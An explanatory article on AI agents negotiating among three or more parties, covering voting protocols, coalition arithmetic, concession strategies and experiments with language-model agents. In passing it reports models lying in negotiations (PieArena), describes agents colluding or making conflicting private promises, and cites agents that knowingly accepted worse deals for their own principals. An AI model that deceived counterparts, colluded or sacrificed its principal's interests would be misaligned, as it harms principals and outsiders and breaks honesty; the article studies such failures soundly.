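# AI agents that negotiate and coordinate among three or more parties: how they work, how they fail, and when to rely on them

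## What changes when a third party joins

Multi-party negotiation is bargaining among three or more sides who each want something from a common agreement and cannot get it by giving orders. It produces treaties, coalition governments and shared pipelines. People have mostly done this themselves or through lawyers and brokers. Software agents can now do parts of it. These programs take instructions from a person or an organisation, exchange offers with others and, in some systems, close the deal.

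Most of the newer agents run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to generate more. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes such an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through the tools its software provides, observes the result and plans again. In a negotiation, the action is usually a message or an offer. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal, and the two together make one party. An agent's actions can depart from what its principal wants. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900.

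### Three firms and a warehouse

Suppose a grocer, a brewer and a toolmaker, each with its own agent, are considering renting a warehouse together. A deal must settle three issues: the site (north or south of the city), how to split the rent of €300,000 a year, and the opening date (March or September). The table gives invented figures, in thousands of euros a year, for what the warehouse would be worth to each firm before rent if it opened in March.

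| Site | Grocer | Brewer | Toolmaker | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 200 | 140 | 70 | 410 |
| South | 120 | 150 | 170 | 440 |

A September opening would cost the brewer 20, because it would miss the summer, and save the toolmaker 10 in overlapping leases.

Without a deal, each firm keeps its present arrangements, which are worth 20 to it. This is its reservation value, the least it should accept. (Negotiation courses call the fallback itself the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".) If the firms agree on the south site in March, with the grocer paying 80, the brewer 100 and the toolmaker 120, they net 40, 50 and 50, so each does better than its 20. The toolmaker prefers September, but the date matters twice as much to the brewer, and the toolmaker can ask for lower rent in return for accepting March.

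Whether a deal is feasible depends on whose consent it needs. The protocol is the set of rules for who may propose, who may respond and when a deal is made. One of these, the decision rule, specifies how many parties, or which ones, must accept. Party $i$ gets $u_i(d)$ from deal $d$ and has reservation value $r_i$. If everyone must accept, $d$ is feasible when $u_i(d) \geq r_i$ for every party. If any two of the three suffice, the inequality only has to hold for two.

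### What is new with three

Suppose the firms have agreed in advance to be bound by a two-out-of-three vote. The grocer's agent can then propose the north site, with rents of 120 for the grocer, 80 for the brewer and 100 for the toolmaker. The grocer nets 80 and the brewer 60, both better than under the south deal, so the proposal passes. The toolmaker nets −30 and would have been better off not negotiating. With two parties, this cannot happen unless one decides for the other. An instruction never to accept less than the reservation value protects a principal well when the deal needs its consent, but hardly at all under majority rule, because the other parties can approve the deal without it.

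Two of the firms can also leave and deal with each other. If the north site has a smaller building, big enough for two, at 240 a year, the grocer and the brewer would clear 100 there between them, against the 90 they get together from the south deal. To keep them in, the toolmaker would have to take on more of the rent (130 would be enough, leaving it 40). The problem of coalition stability is whether any division can prevent every such departure, but even the possibility of one makes the reservation value harder to determine. With three parties, unlike with two, "no deal" can mean more than one situation. If the toolmaker refuses, the other two may each fall back to 20 or may share 100. The toolmaker's own 20 may vanish too, if it comes from subletting space that the brewer gives up when it moves north. A principal who gives its agent a single walk-away number is therefore guessing what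 the other parties will do.

Refusals become harder to trace. Suppose all three parties must accept the south deal, the ballot is secret, and the deal fails. A grocer that voted yes then has two suspects, and the brewer's agent can tell it privately that the toolmaker blocked the deal. Open ballots help only partly, since a party may vote no because of a demand that another made out of sight. Reid and colleagues list attribution, which means tracing an outcome to the agents and principals whose actions produced it, among the governance practices that multi-agent systems strain, and add that some outcomes have no single point of failure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty for agents that learn from experience. When several act in a complex environment, it can be unclear whose action caused the good or bad result.

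A promise to one party can also hurt another. The rents must add up to 300, so if the grocer's agent privately assures the brewer's agent that it will back a share of 80 instead of 100, someone else must pay the missing 20, most likely the toolmaker, which was not in the conversation. Or the grocer's agent might promise March to the brewer and September to the toolmaker and keep both friendly until the vote. Only someone who sees both conversations can tell that the promises conflict.

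### How fast the possibilities multiply

A coalition is a subset of the parties that acts together. Counting single parties and the full group, $n$ parties can form $2^n - 1$ coalitions, since each party is either in or out and the empty set is excluded. There are also several ways to divide all the parties into separate groups. Three firms can be divided in five ways: all together, all apart, and three ways of pairing two firms and leaving the third alone.

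| Parties | Pairs | Non-empty coalitions | Ways to split into groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 15 | 63 | 203 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,023 | 115,975 |

The last column lists the Bell numbers, which start from $B_0 = 1$ and follow the rule $B_{n+1} = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k} B_k$. The rule holds because, when a new party joins $n$ others, the $k$ parties outside its group can be chosen in $\binom{n}{k}$ ways and divided into groups in $B_k$ ways.

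Ten parties can form 1,023 coalitions, and each party belongs to 512 of them. A computer can list the coalitions quickly, but somebody has to estimate what each could achieve by itself. Ten parties can also hold 45 different private two-way conversations, and each party is absent from 36 of them. Testing gets harder too as agents are added. Reid and colleagues point out that the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and that runs from an identical start can end differently, so evaluators need many repetitions to gather evidence.

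### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort the failures of groups of agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' objectives agree. (They treat plain incompetence and weak security separately, as things that can feed any of these failures.)

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals. To demonstrate it, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The experiment shows that agents can each follow a sound convention and still block the road, but the 77.5% failure rate doesn't indicate how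 often this happens elsewhere, because the researchers deliberately chose conventions that conflict.

Conflict is failure to cooperate because goals differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning another outcome would make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. If the three firms end up with no warehouse, that is conflict in this sense, because the south deal would give each firm more than 20. The north deal that won the vote is also conflict. It nets the firms 80, 60 and −30, while the south site with rents of 35, 85 and 180 would net them 85, 65 and −10, so even the two winners would have done better. Hammond and colleagues stress that making each agent more faithful to its own principal does not fix this, since faithful agents inherit their principals' conflicts.

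Collusion is cooperation that harms people outside the group or breaks the rules the agents were given. If the three firms used their shared warehouse to fix delivery prices, their customers would pay more. Hammond and colleagues note that there is no universal definition, that the usual ones involve secrecy, and that it may be hard to ascribe any intent to a basic trading algorithm. With three parties, the outsider who is harmed may be part of the same negotiation. Whether the grocer's private pact with the brewer counts as collusion or as ordinary coalition-building depends on what the three firms had agreed about side deals.

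Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They are less hopeful about the other two problems, which come from the agents' objectives and may get worse as agents become more capable.

### Where such agents are in use

Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups to describe the situation in mid-2026, and found that organisations rarely connect agents to one another deliberately. The live negotiating systems they describe mostly have people on the other side. Pactum's agents bargain within preset limits with the human staff of Walmart's suppliers. HappyRobot's agents negotiate rates and book freight by phone and email for operators including DHL, Ryder and Flexport, and the carriers they deal with are still largely human. Each of these negotiations has only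 two parties, even though the agents deal with many suppliers and carriers.

Automated systems compete with many rivals at once in markets. Retailers run pricing software that reacts to competitors' live prices many times a day, and Tesla's Autobidder places market bids for the Hornsdale battery in South Australia. These systems submit prices and bids, and the market's rules determine the outcome, so no group has to agree on a common deal.

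Experiments have gone further than commerce. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI developer Anthropic let agents running on its Claude models buy and sell their belongings without human sign-off. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Several buyers sometimes bid up the same item, but each sale was still between one buyer and one seller. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model. They sold for less and paid more, but did not notice. On a seven-point fairness scale where 4 meant balanced, deals made by the weaker model were rated 4.06 and those made by the stronger model 4.05. The participants were all colleagues who had volunteered, so the results might differ in a harsher market.

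In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), staff in six offices sent agents onto an open trading floor to exchange books. Each agent knew its principal only from a chat of about five minutes. When asked which of two books its principal would prefer, an agent matched the person's own ranking 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic attributed the market's shortfall mostly to this missing information and judged that the agents traded well. According to The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, a Russian-language news report, the more cooperative agents sometimes knowingly accepted a worse swap for their own principals so that every participant, including people outside the trade, would get a book.

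There are also early industry demonstrations with several companies' agents. In MACH Alliance's *When your agent negotiates against someone else's*, one buyer's agent negotiates with several suppliers' agents, using a draft standard labelled as unsuitable for production. The demonstration in Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) has one buyer, three travel sellers and an arbiter made of ordinary code. The arbiter sets a price halfway between a seller's minimum and either the buyer's maximum or the list price, whichever is lower, so three sellers require three separate two-party calculations. The demonstration's developer, who has an incentive to be optimistic, writes that agents able to complete such transactions are "not practical yet".

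None of these accounts describes a live deployment in which agents for three or more organisations settle one joint agreement like the warehouse one. That fits the assessment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that agents have trouble working with long-lived peers that have their own goals, and every counterpart in a negotiation is such a peer. The same paper says agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result.

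### Why two-party scores do not carry over

The evidence on two-party bargaining is much better, and some of it favors the agents. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on cases from an MBA negotiation course and matched one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5, against students finishing that course. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average when negotiating the price of a property. The students took 53.8% in a seven-issue job negotiation for which they had just been coached, but their lead was not statistically significant. The models also respected their fallbacks 95% to 100% of the time. But without extra planning software, Grok 4 lied at a rate of about 11% and Gemini 3 Pro at about 40%.

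Every PieArena case has two parties, and either can refuse a deal and take a guaranteed fallback. High compliance therefore shows that the agents can hold to a minimum that the rules let them secure by refusing, but it is little evidence of how well they would protect a principal when a vote can pass without its consent. With only two parties, the cases also can't test whether two players would shut out a third, or whether one would tell different listeners different stories. It is hard to say whether more listeners would make deception easier or harder, since they could compare notes and catch a liar. Adding parties would also require many more runs. If no model plays itself, thirteen models can fill two distinct roles in 156 ways, three roles in 1,716 ways, and six in over 1.2 million, before any repetition, so a six-party version could test only a sample of the combinations.

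## Rules for proposing and voting

With the same preferences, the three firms in the warehouse example could reach quite different deals under different protocols. People in a meeting fill gaps in the rules with custom, but software can't, so the designer has to write down every rule.

### Taking turns

Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, call stacked alternating offers the most widely adopted protocol for more than two agents. Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues (2017), in *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, define it as an extension of two-party haggling. It works like this:

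1. The agents take turns in a fixed order, one turn each per round. The first makes an offer, and all the others see it immediately.
2. The next agent accepts that offer, replaces it with one of its own, or walks away.
3. The turn passes on, and each agent has the same three choices about whichever offer is the latest.
4. A deal exists once all the other agents have accepted an offer in the turns directly after it. With $n$ parties that takes $n-1$ acceptances in a row. (The protocol assumes that the proposer finds its own offer acceptable.)
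5. The negotiation fails if anyone walks away or time runs out.

*A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* (Stern, Kraus and Sarne, 2022) uses an environment adopted from a yearly competition for negotiating agents. Utilities shrink by a discount factor each round, and each agent knows only its own utility function.

The table below shows one way the warehouse negotiation could run. Rents are listed in the order grocer, brewer, toolmaker. The last three columns show what each firm would net, in thousands of euros a year. Each firm's reservation value is 20.

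| Turn | Agent | Action | Grocer | Brewer | Toolmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grocer | Offers north, March, rents 140/110/50 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | Brewer | Offers south, March, rents 90/80/130 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| 3 | Toolmaker | Offers south, September, rents 90/100/110 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| 4 | Grocer | Offers south, March, rents 80/100/120 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | Brewer | Accepts | 40 | 50 | 50 |
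| 6 | Toolmaker | Accepts | 40 | 50 | 50 |

At turn 2 the brewer could have taken 30, which beats its fallback, but it tries for 70. Its counter-offer removes the grocer's offer before the toolmaker has answered, so the other two never learn that the toolmaker could just about have lived with it. By turn 4 the grocer has heard March from the brewer and September from the toolmaker. It doesn't care about the date itself, so it goes back to March and takes 10 off its own rent. Both others accept. (How agents choose such offers, and when they should accept, is the next section's subject.)

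No party is bound until all of them have accepted. If the toolmaker had countered at turn 6, the brewer's acceptance at turn 5 would have lapsed, but the others would now know that the brewer will settle for 50. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues found that lapsed acceptances can also stall a negotiation among agents that concede only in response to others' new offers, unless the agents count an acceptance as a concession too.

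### A mediator with one draft

A neutral mediator can make all the proposals instead. *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) reports simulations of a procedure in which the mediator starts with a random draft and asks each agent to vote yes or no. If all say yes, that draft becomes the base. The mediator then changes one item in the base and asks again, for a fixed number of rounds, and the last draft that everyone accepted is the result. The agents don't have to reveal their utility functions or come up with offers.

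This can get stuck. Suppose the warehouse mediator's base is the grocer's opening offer, which nets the firms 60, 30 and 20. Moving the site south at the same rents would leave the grocer at −20, so it would vote no. Switching to September would cost the brewer 20. Changing only the rents would take money from at least one firm. But the south site in March with rents of 50, 110 and 140 would net 70, 40 and 30, which is better for all three. To reach that deal, the mediator must change the site and the rents together, or go through a draft that at least one firm dislikes.

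*Multilateral Mediated Negotiation Protocols with Feedback* (Aydoğan, Hindriks and Jonker) describes a related weakness, in which a party that likes the first draft very much may block all later drafts, even ones that would suit most of the others better.

Klein and colleagues measured this loss with two simulated agents and a contract of 100 yes-or-no clauses, which allows about $10^{30}$ possible contracts. The final contract reached 86% of the best possible total when both agents voted only for improvements, and 98% when both tolerated some losses early on. But a tolerant agent facing a stubborn one got only 51% of its own best result, while the stubborn one got 99%, so neither has a good reason to be tolerant first.

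They put the tolerance into the mediator, which sometimes builds on a draft that the agents have voted down. When agents honestly marked their votes "strong" or "weak", totals came to about 99% of the optimum. A mediator that can override a rejection may finish on a draft that leaves some party below its reservation value, so the protocol needs a closing vote where every party's consent matters.

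Klein and colleagues note that the method extends to any number of voters, but they tested it with two. It probably gets slower as the group grows. If each party independently had a 50% chance of liking a random change, two parties would both like it one time in four, while all six parties in a larger group would like it one time in 64.

More informative feedback from agents can reduce the number of rounds needed. Aydoğan, Hindriks and Jonker let agents answer "better", "worse" or "same" so that the mediator could learn each agent's preferences. On a problem with 3,072 possible outcomes, the version that collected this feedback and then held a vote finished in about 30 rounds and, when the limit was 50, did better on average than plain voting. With a limit of 500 rounds, plain voting by loss-tolerant agents did better. The shorter limit seems more relevant to agents built on language models,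 because every message takes time and money.

### Bids first, votes after

In their 2017 paper, Aydoğan and colleagues also define a protocol that separates proposing from voting. Every agent submits a bid, then all of them vote on each bid in turn, and the first bid that everyone accepts wins. If no bid wins, a new round starts. No agent can remove another's bid, and all agents see every vote, but none can leave the negotiation before the deadline.

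One study compared stacked alternating offers with a voting protocol on ten three-party scenarios, running 600 negotiations for each protocol with the same simple conceding strategy. Stacked alternating offers gave a higher total utility in every scenario. In the scenario with the widest gap, the totals were 2.36 for stacked alternating offers and 2.01 for voting, out of a possible 3. I don't think this shows that voting is worse in general, because each negotiation lasted three minutes and voting takes time.

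The agents completed about 15,000 rounds of alternating offers but only 3,000 of bidding and voting, because a round with three bids and nine votes takes 12 actions instead of 3. Aydoğan and colleagues suspect that this difference affected the results and propose a rerun with equal numbers of rounds. An agent built on a language model could vote on all three bids in one message, which would remove much of the disadvantage.

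### How many must agree

All the protocols described so far need everyone's consent, but a vote can require less. *Orchestrating Organizational Politics* (2024) describes the usual decision rules by the number of yes votes a proposal needs, including the proposer's own. If all $n$ parties must vote yes, any party can block the proposal. If just over half must, a simple majority decides, and if one vote is enough, the proposer decides alone. A designer can also give a veto to one named party, such as the firm that will sign the lease. *MOPaC* (2022) proposes letting some of the parties make a deal without the rest.

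David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 model of bargaining in legislatures shows how much the decision rule benefits the proposer. Eraslan and Merlo (2017) describe it for any number $q$ of required votes in *Some Unpleasant Bargaining Arithmetic?*. In the model, $n$ parties have one unit to divide. Each round, one party is chosen at random, with probability $1/n$ for each, to propose a division, and all the parties vote on it without amendment. If at least $q$ parties vote yes, the proposal passes and the game ends. Otherwise there is another round, and the proposer is again chosen at random. A share obtained one round later is worth only $\delta$ times as much, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. If the parties never agree, they all get nothing.

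Assume that the parties behave the same way in every round, whatever happened before. Let $v$ be what a party expects as a round begins. The parties are alike and the first proposal passes, so they expect equal parts of the whole unit, and $v = 1/n$. A party that helps to vote a proposal down can expect $\delta v = \delta/n$, so it accepts that much or more. The proposer buys the $q-1$ votes it needs at this price, offers the other parties nothing, and keeps

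$$1 - \frac{(q-1)\,\delta}{n}.$$

Under majority rule with an odd number of parties, $q-1 = (n-1)/2$ and the proposer keeps $1 - \delta(n-1)/(2n)$. Under unanimity, $q-1 = n-1$ and the proposer keeps $1 - \delta(n-1)/n$. With three parties and $\delta = 0.9$, the proposer must give 0.30 to each party whose vote it needs, so it keeps 0.70 under majority rule and 0.40 under unanimity.

A veto changes the prices. Suppose a proposal needs the veto holder plus one other party. Let $a$ be the veto holder's expected share and $b$ each of the others'. The veto holder proposes a third of the time and pays $\delta b$ for one vote. The rest of the time, the proposer has to pay it $\delta a$. This gives

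$$a = \tfrac{1}{3}(1-\delta b) + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\delta a, \qquad a + 2b = 1,$$

and so $a = (2-\delta)/(6-5\delta)$, or 0.73 when $\delta = 0.9$. The table compares the three rules.

| Decision rule | Proposer | Proposer keeps | The other two get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of three | Any party | 0.70 | 0.30 and 0 |
| All three | Any party | 0.40 | 0.30 and 0.30 |
| Veto holder plus one | Veto holder | 0.88 | 0.12 and 0 |
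| Veto holder plus one | Another party | 0.34 | 0.66 (veto holder) and 0 |

As $\delta$ approaches 1, the veto holder's expected share approaches the whole unit, a result that Eraslan and Merlo credit to Winter (1996). Without a veto holder, each party expects a third before the draw under either rule. Majority rule only makes the outcome more variable, which may matter a good deal to a principal who negotiates once. The zero in the table is the worst outcome in the model, because the excluded party ends up where it would be without a deal, but in the warehouse vote the toolmaker fell to −30 because the majority could also commit it to paying rent.

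These shares depend on details of the protocol. In *Recognition without Replacement in Legislative Bargaining*, nobody proposes a second time until everyone has had a turn, and the proposer's share is smaller. In *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, Britz and Gersbach (2026) study the version in which members can amend a proposal before the final vote, and find longer delays and less equal divisions than Baron and Ferejohn predicted.

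Unanimity doesn't always produce a more equal split than majority rule, either. In Eraslan and Merlo's model, the amount to be divided depends on who proposes. Suppose one party's plan would create 100 and each of the other two parties' plans only 70, with $\delta = 0.9$ as before. Under unanimity, the strong party can block the other plans and wait for its turn to propose. Waiting is worth 75 to it, more than the 70 that either other plan would create, so only its own plan ever passes, and it keeps all 100. Under majority rule, the two weaker parties could pass a 70 plan without it, which gives them some bargaining power.

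Unanimity can also be slow. In a theoretical model, Piazolo and Vanberg (2024) find that responders accept a given share more readily under majority rule, while a proposer under unanimity often prefers an offer that has some chance of failing. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, trace delay to parties that announce a minimum share before a round and may then be unable to retract it. The others can leave such a party out under majority rule but not under unanimity.

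### What language models do with a veto

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) tested both rules on language models. One model played all three parties, one party chose the only final offer, and all three voted on it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played 12 games with conflicting interests, each with two versions of the messages, for a total of 24 votes per rule. Majority rule passed 15 offers, and every one left a party worse off than no deal. Unanimity passed two, both good for everyone. Unanimity prevented harm mostly by producing no deal, even though each game contained a plan that would have benefited all three parties.

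The proposers were the problem. In 60 further games under unanimity, played by the open model Qwen3-Next-80B, the party at risk always asked for a plan that would help everyone, but only six games ended in such a deal. In one game, the three parties would get 41, 42 and 42 without a deal, and the party at risk asked for a plan giving them 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead offered one giving them 77, 33 and 71, lost the vote and got 41.

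When Ali showed the proposer how many parties would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. That is a large improvement, but picking a plan at random would have done about as well, because half of the plans on the menu were good for everyone. The model also knew all the payoffs and had only one attempt. A proposer that could try again after a failed vote might do better, but we can't tell from Ali's design.

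The voting in the Qwen experiments was sound. Voters approved every offer that helped all three parties, and the party facing a loss rejected every harmful one. A record of the ballots alone would make the party that voted no seem responsible for a failed negotiation. Anyone who wants to work out later why the negotiation failed should also keep the requests and rejected drafts.

### Why theory gives no single right answer

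When two parties take turns making offers, theory predicts a single division. Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that if both are equally patient, with discount factor $\delta$, the first proposer gets a share of $1/(1+\delta)$, which is 0.53 at $\delta = 0.9$, and the other accepts at once. Avner Shaked found that the outcome is no longer unique when three parties must all agree. If $\delta$ is at least one half, any division can be the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party could gain by changing its own plan at any point, even after an unexpected move.

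In an extreme case, everyone expects the division (0, 0.5, 0.5), so the grocer, who proposes first, gets nothing. Suppose the grocer proposes (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) instead. Under the strategies, when a proposer departs from the expected division, a responder who was offered half or less rejects the proposal, and everyone then expects that responder to receive the whole unit in the next round. Such a responder always exists, because two parties can't both get more than half. Here the brewer rejects 0.4 now because it expects 1 in the next round, which is worth 0.9 today. The threat is credible because anyone who departs from the new plan meets the same response.

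To escape, the grocer would have to offer each of the two responders at least 0.9, but it has only 1 to divide. With a single responder, it could offer 0.9 and keep 0.1, so the argument fails when there are only two parties.

Eraslan and Merlo acknowledge that there are many equilibria even under unanimity, and say that requiring the parties to ignore the past typically leaves just one. The 0.40 above depends on that requirement, which is a strong one for agents that see the whole transcript and can react to it. Majority rule also allows many equilibria in larger groups. According to a course wiki's summary, *Baron Ferejohn (1989)*, any division is possible with five or more parties if $\delta$ exceeds $(n+2)/(2(n-1))$, which is 0.875 for five.

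So an evaluator can't treat 0.40 as the single correct answer and mark a three-party agent down for getting 0.25. The evaluator can still check whether each party got at least its reservation value and whether another deal would have been better for all of them.

### Choosing the winner by choosing the order

Majority votes can also form a cycle in which each option loses to another, as the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in the 1780s. Suppose the firms have settled on the south site in March and are voting on three ways to split the rent.

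| Plan | Rents | Grocer nets | Brewer nets | Toolmaker nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50/100/150 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Y | 100/80/120 | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| Z | 70/130/100 | 50 | 20 | 70 |

The brewer and the toolmaker prefer Y to X, the grocer and the toolmaker prefer Z to Y, and the grocer and the brewer prefer X to Z. Whichever plan is ahead, two of the three firms prefer another.

An agent that sets the order of the votes can decide which plan wins. Two plans meet in the first vote, the winner meets the remaining plan, and the remaining plan always wins. If X meets Y first, Y wins and then loses to Z. If Y meets Z first, Z wins and then loses to X. If Z meets X first, X wins and then loses to Y. An agent acting for the grocer would therefore start with Y against Z, so that X wins and the grocer gets 70.

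Voters who look ahead don't remove this power. If X meets Y first, the brewer can see that Y would go on to lose to Z, which nets it only 20, so it votes for X, and X then beats Z. The grocer would simply choose this order instead. (Voting against one's real preference is one of the manipulations that a later section takes up.)

Requiring unanimity stops the cycle, because no plan can replace another without hurting someone, but then the firms keep whichever plan they adopt first. Setting the order at random would at least prevent any one agent from choosing it. An agent has even more control over the agenda when it picks the only proposal that reaches a vote, as in Ali's games.

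### What A2A and MCP leave to the designer

Two communication standards now carry much of the traffic between agents, and *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) explains what each one covers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets one agent find another and hand it a task. A2A specifies a message format, the stages of a task (such as submitted, working, waiting for input, completed or failed), and "Agent Cards" that list what an agent can do.

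Neither standard determines who may propose, how many must accept or what happens if nobody does, and neither checks whether a deal is efficient or fair. Two agents can exchange valid A2A messages and still disagree about whether they have a contract. Adding a third agent creates a further gap, because the stacked alternating offers protocol requires every agent to see each offer at once, while A2A is built around one agent dealing with another. The designer has to add something that shows all the parties the same offers in the same order.

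Albayaydh and Zhao propose writing negotiation rules as templates that travel inside A2A messages. Their bargaining template requires each offer to carry a turn number, the proposed shares and a fixed deadline. A program between the agents returns messages that break a rule, flags suspicious ones (such as an offer worse for its sender than the previous one) and logs everything. It can't detect pressure or misleading arguments in otherwise valid messages. The template has only two roles, proposer and responder, so a three-party version would need new rules for turn order and counting acceptances.

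Their bargaining tests also had two parties. Two fairly small models from Meta's open Llama family divided two goods that they valued differently, 30 times under each condition. With the template, every run ended in a deal. Without it, 90% and 93% did, and a check of the transcripts raised the 90% to about 97%. The message checker made results more consistent but hardly raised their average quality. With the template alone, the smaller model reached 76% of the possible total value, compared with 75% from halving both goods.

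In all 60 runs of an auction test with three bidders, the item went to the bidder who valued it most. But bidders don't have to agree with one another, so the result is weak evidence about joint deals.

In the one test that required three agents to agree, they had six rounds to settle on exactly the same assignment of five tasks, each knowing only its own costs and the current proposal. They succeeded in one of 24 runs, and that assignment reached 52% of the achievable efficiency. Albayaydh and Zhao report that they kept no transcripts, that they ran out of computing quota before trying the versions with templates and checks, and that a programming gap gave the agents the same strict instructions in every condition. The failure may therefore come from the test, the small model or the difficulty of three-way agreement. For the next attempt, the researchers suggest more rounds, a stronger model,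 or accepting a majority instead of all three. Majority voting would make agreement easier partly by letting two agents push the costly tasks onto the third.

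## How agents choose offers and decide what to accept

Within a protocol, each agent needs a strategy for how much to ask for, when to ask for less, and which offers to take. Programmers have written explicit rules for this since the 1990s. Agents built on language models mostly work from written instructions instead, which makes their concessions harder to predict.

### Conceding by the clock

The simplest rule ties an agent's demands to the time left. Albayaydh and Zhao credit Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, who published in 1998, with concession rules of this kind. In a common version, the agent starts by asking for the most it hopes to get, $u_{\max}$, and comes down to its reservation value $r$ by the deadline $T$. At time $t$ it aims for

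$$u(t) = r + (u_{\max} - r)\left(1 - (t/T)^{1/e}\right).$$

The programmer chooses $e$. At $e = 1$ the demand falls in a straight line. A smaller $e$ keeps it high until shortly before the deadline, and a larger one gives most of the ground away early. Suppose the grocer's agent in the warehouse negotiation opens by asking for 60 and has a reservation value of 20. Its target then falls like this:

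| Time used | Holds out ($e = 0.2$) | Steady ($e = 1$) | Gives way early ($e = 5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 25% | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| 50% | 59 | 40 | 25 |
| 75% | 51 | 30 | 22 |
| 90% | 36 | 24 | 21 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 20 |

An agent can use the same curve to decide what to accept. It typically takes any offer worth at least as much to it as the one it was about to make. The south deal that nets the grocer 40 would therefore become acceptable after 3% of the negotiating time on the early curve, 50% on the steady one, and 87% for the agent that holds out.

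Many deals are worth the same to one party, so an agent with a target still has to choose which deal to propose. The grocer nets 40 from either the north site at a rent of 160 or the south site at a rent of 80. The other two firms would share 70 under the north deal and 100 under the south deal, so the south deal is more likely to pass. An agent that doesn't know the others' values has to guess them from the offers they make and reject. Researchers call this opponent modelling, and many of the more elaborate programmed negotiators depend on it.

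When an agent concedes by the clock, the others can wait for its concessions. If the brewer's agent works out that the grocer's always comes down to 20, it has no reason to concede first. If all three agents hold out, they make nearly all their concessions in the last few turns, which may not leave enough time for everyone to accept the same offer.

### Conceding only when the others do

MiCRO, short for "minimal concession in reply to new offers", ignores the clock. Dave de Jonge introduced it in 2022 for two parties. As Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues describe it, the agent works as follows:

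1. Before the negotiation, it ranks every possible deal from best to worst for its principal.
2. On its turn, it compares the number of different offers it has made with the number it has received. If it has made no more than the other side, it proposes the next deal on its list. If it is ahead, it repeats one of its earlier offers, picked at random.
3. It accepts an offer that is at least as good as the lowest one it would currently propose. It never goes below its reservation value.

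The agent needs only a ranking of the deals, not numerical utilities or a model of its opponent. It placed second among 15 entrants in the 2023 annual competition for negotiating agents.

With three parties, an agent that counts the other side's offers must choose which opponent to match. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues considered matching the opponent that had made the most offers, the average opponent, or the one that had made the fewest. Suppose the brewer has made nine different offers and the toolmaker only one. The grocer's agent would make up to ten offers under the "most" rule, six under the average, and two under the "fewest" rule. The first two rules can be exploited. Two agents that match the most active opponent will keep answering each other's concessions while a stubborn third makes none, and they may end up proposing a deal that suits only the third. The researchers therefore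 chose to match the opponent with the fewest offers.

That version could still get stuck. Suppose the three agents have made 5, 4 and 5 different offers. The first is ahead of the slowest, so it repeats an old offer. The second is due to make a new one, but it prefers the repeated offer to anything it was about to propose, so it accepts. The third rejects the offer and, because it is also ahead, repeats one of its own. The counts are still 5, 4 and 5, and this can repeat every round. Counting an acceptance of a new offer as a concession solves this, because the second agent's count rises to 5 and the others make new offers again.

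Matching the concessions of the slowest party makes sense when everyone must agree, since a deal needs that party's consent. It looks like a mistake when any two of the three parties can make a deal. The grocer and the brewer could settle without the toolmaker, but their agents would stop conceding as soon as the toolmaker's agent did.

Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues then ran a tournament between the new MiCRO and the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 competitions, which used three-party negotiations. The 2016 winner would not run on their software. They took ten scenarios from the 2015 competition, including a car purchase and a holiday. Each negotiation had three agents, and more than one could be of the same type, so the four types gave 20 combinations. Each combination played each scenario six times so that every agent had each set of preferences, for a total of 1,200 negotiations. Utilities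 in the table are out of 100.

| Agent | Average utility | Average when it reached a deal | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 81.4 | 87.5 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent (2018) | 80.5 | 81.7 | 98.3% |
| PonPoko (2017) | 79.6 | 88.1 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 (2015) | 75.8 | 76.5 | 99.0% |

Atlas3 made the most deals but did worst, because it conceded too much to get them. MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent is small, and Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues caution that it may not be statistically significant.

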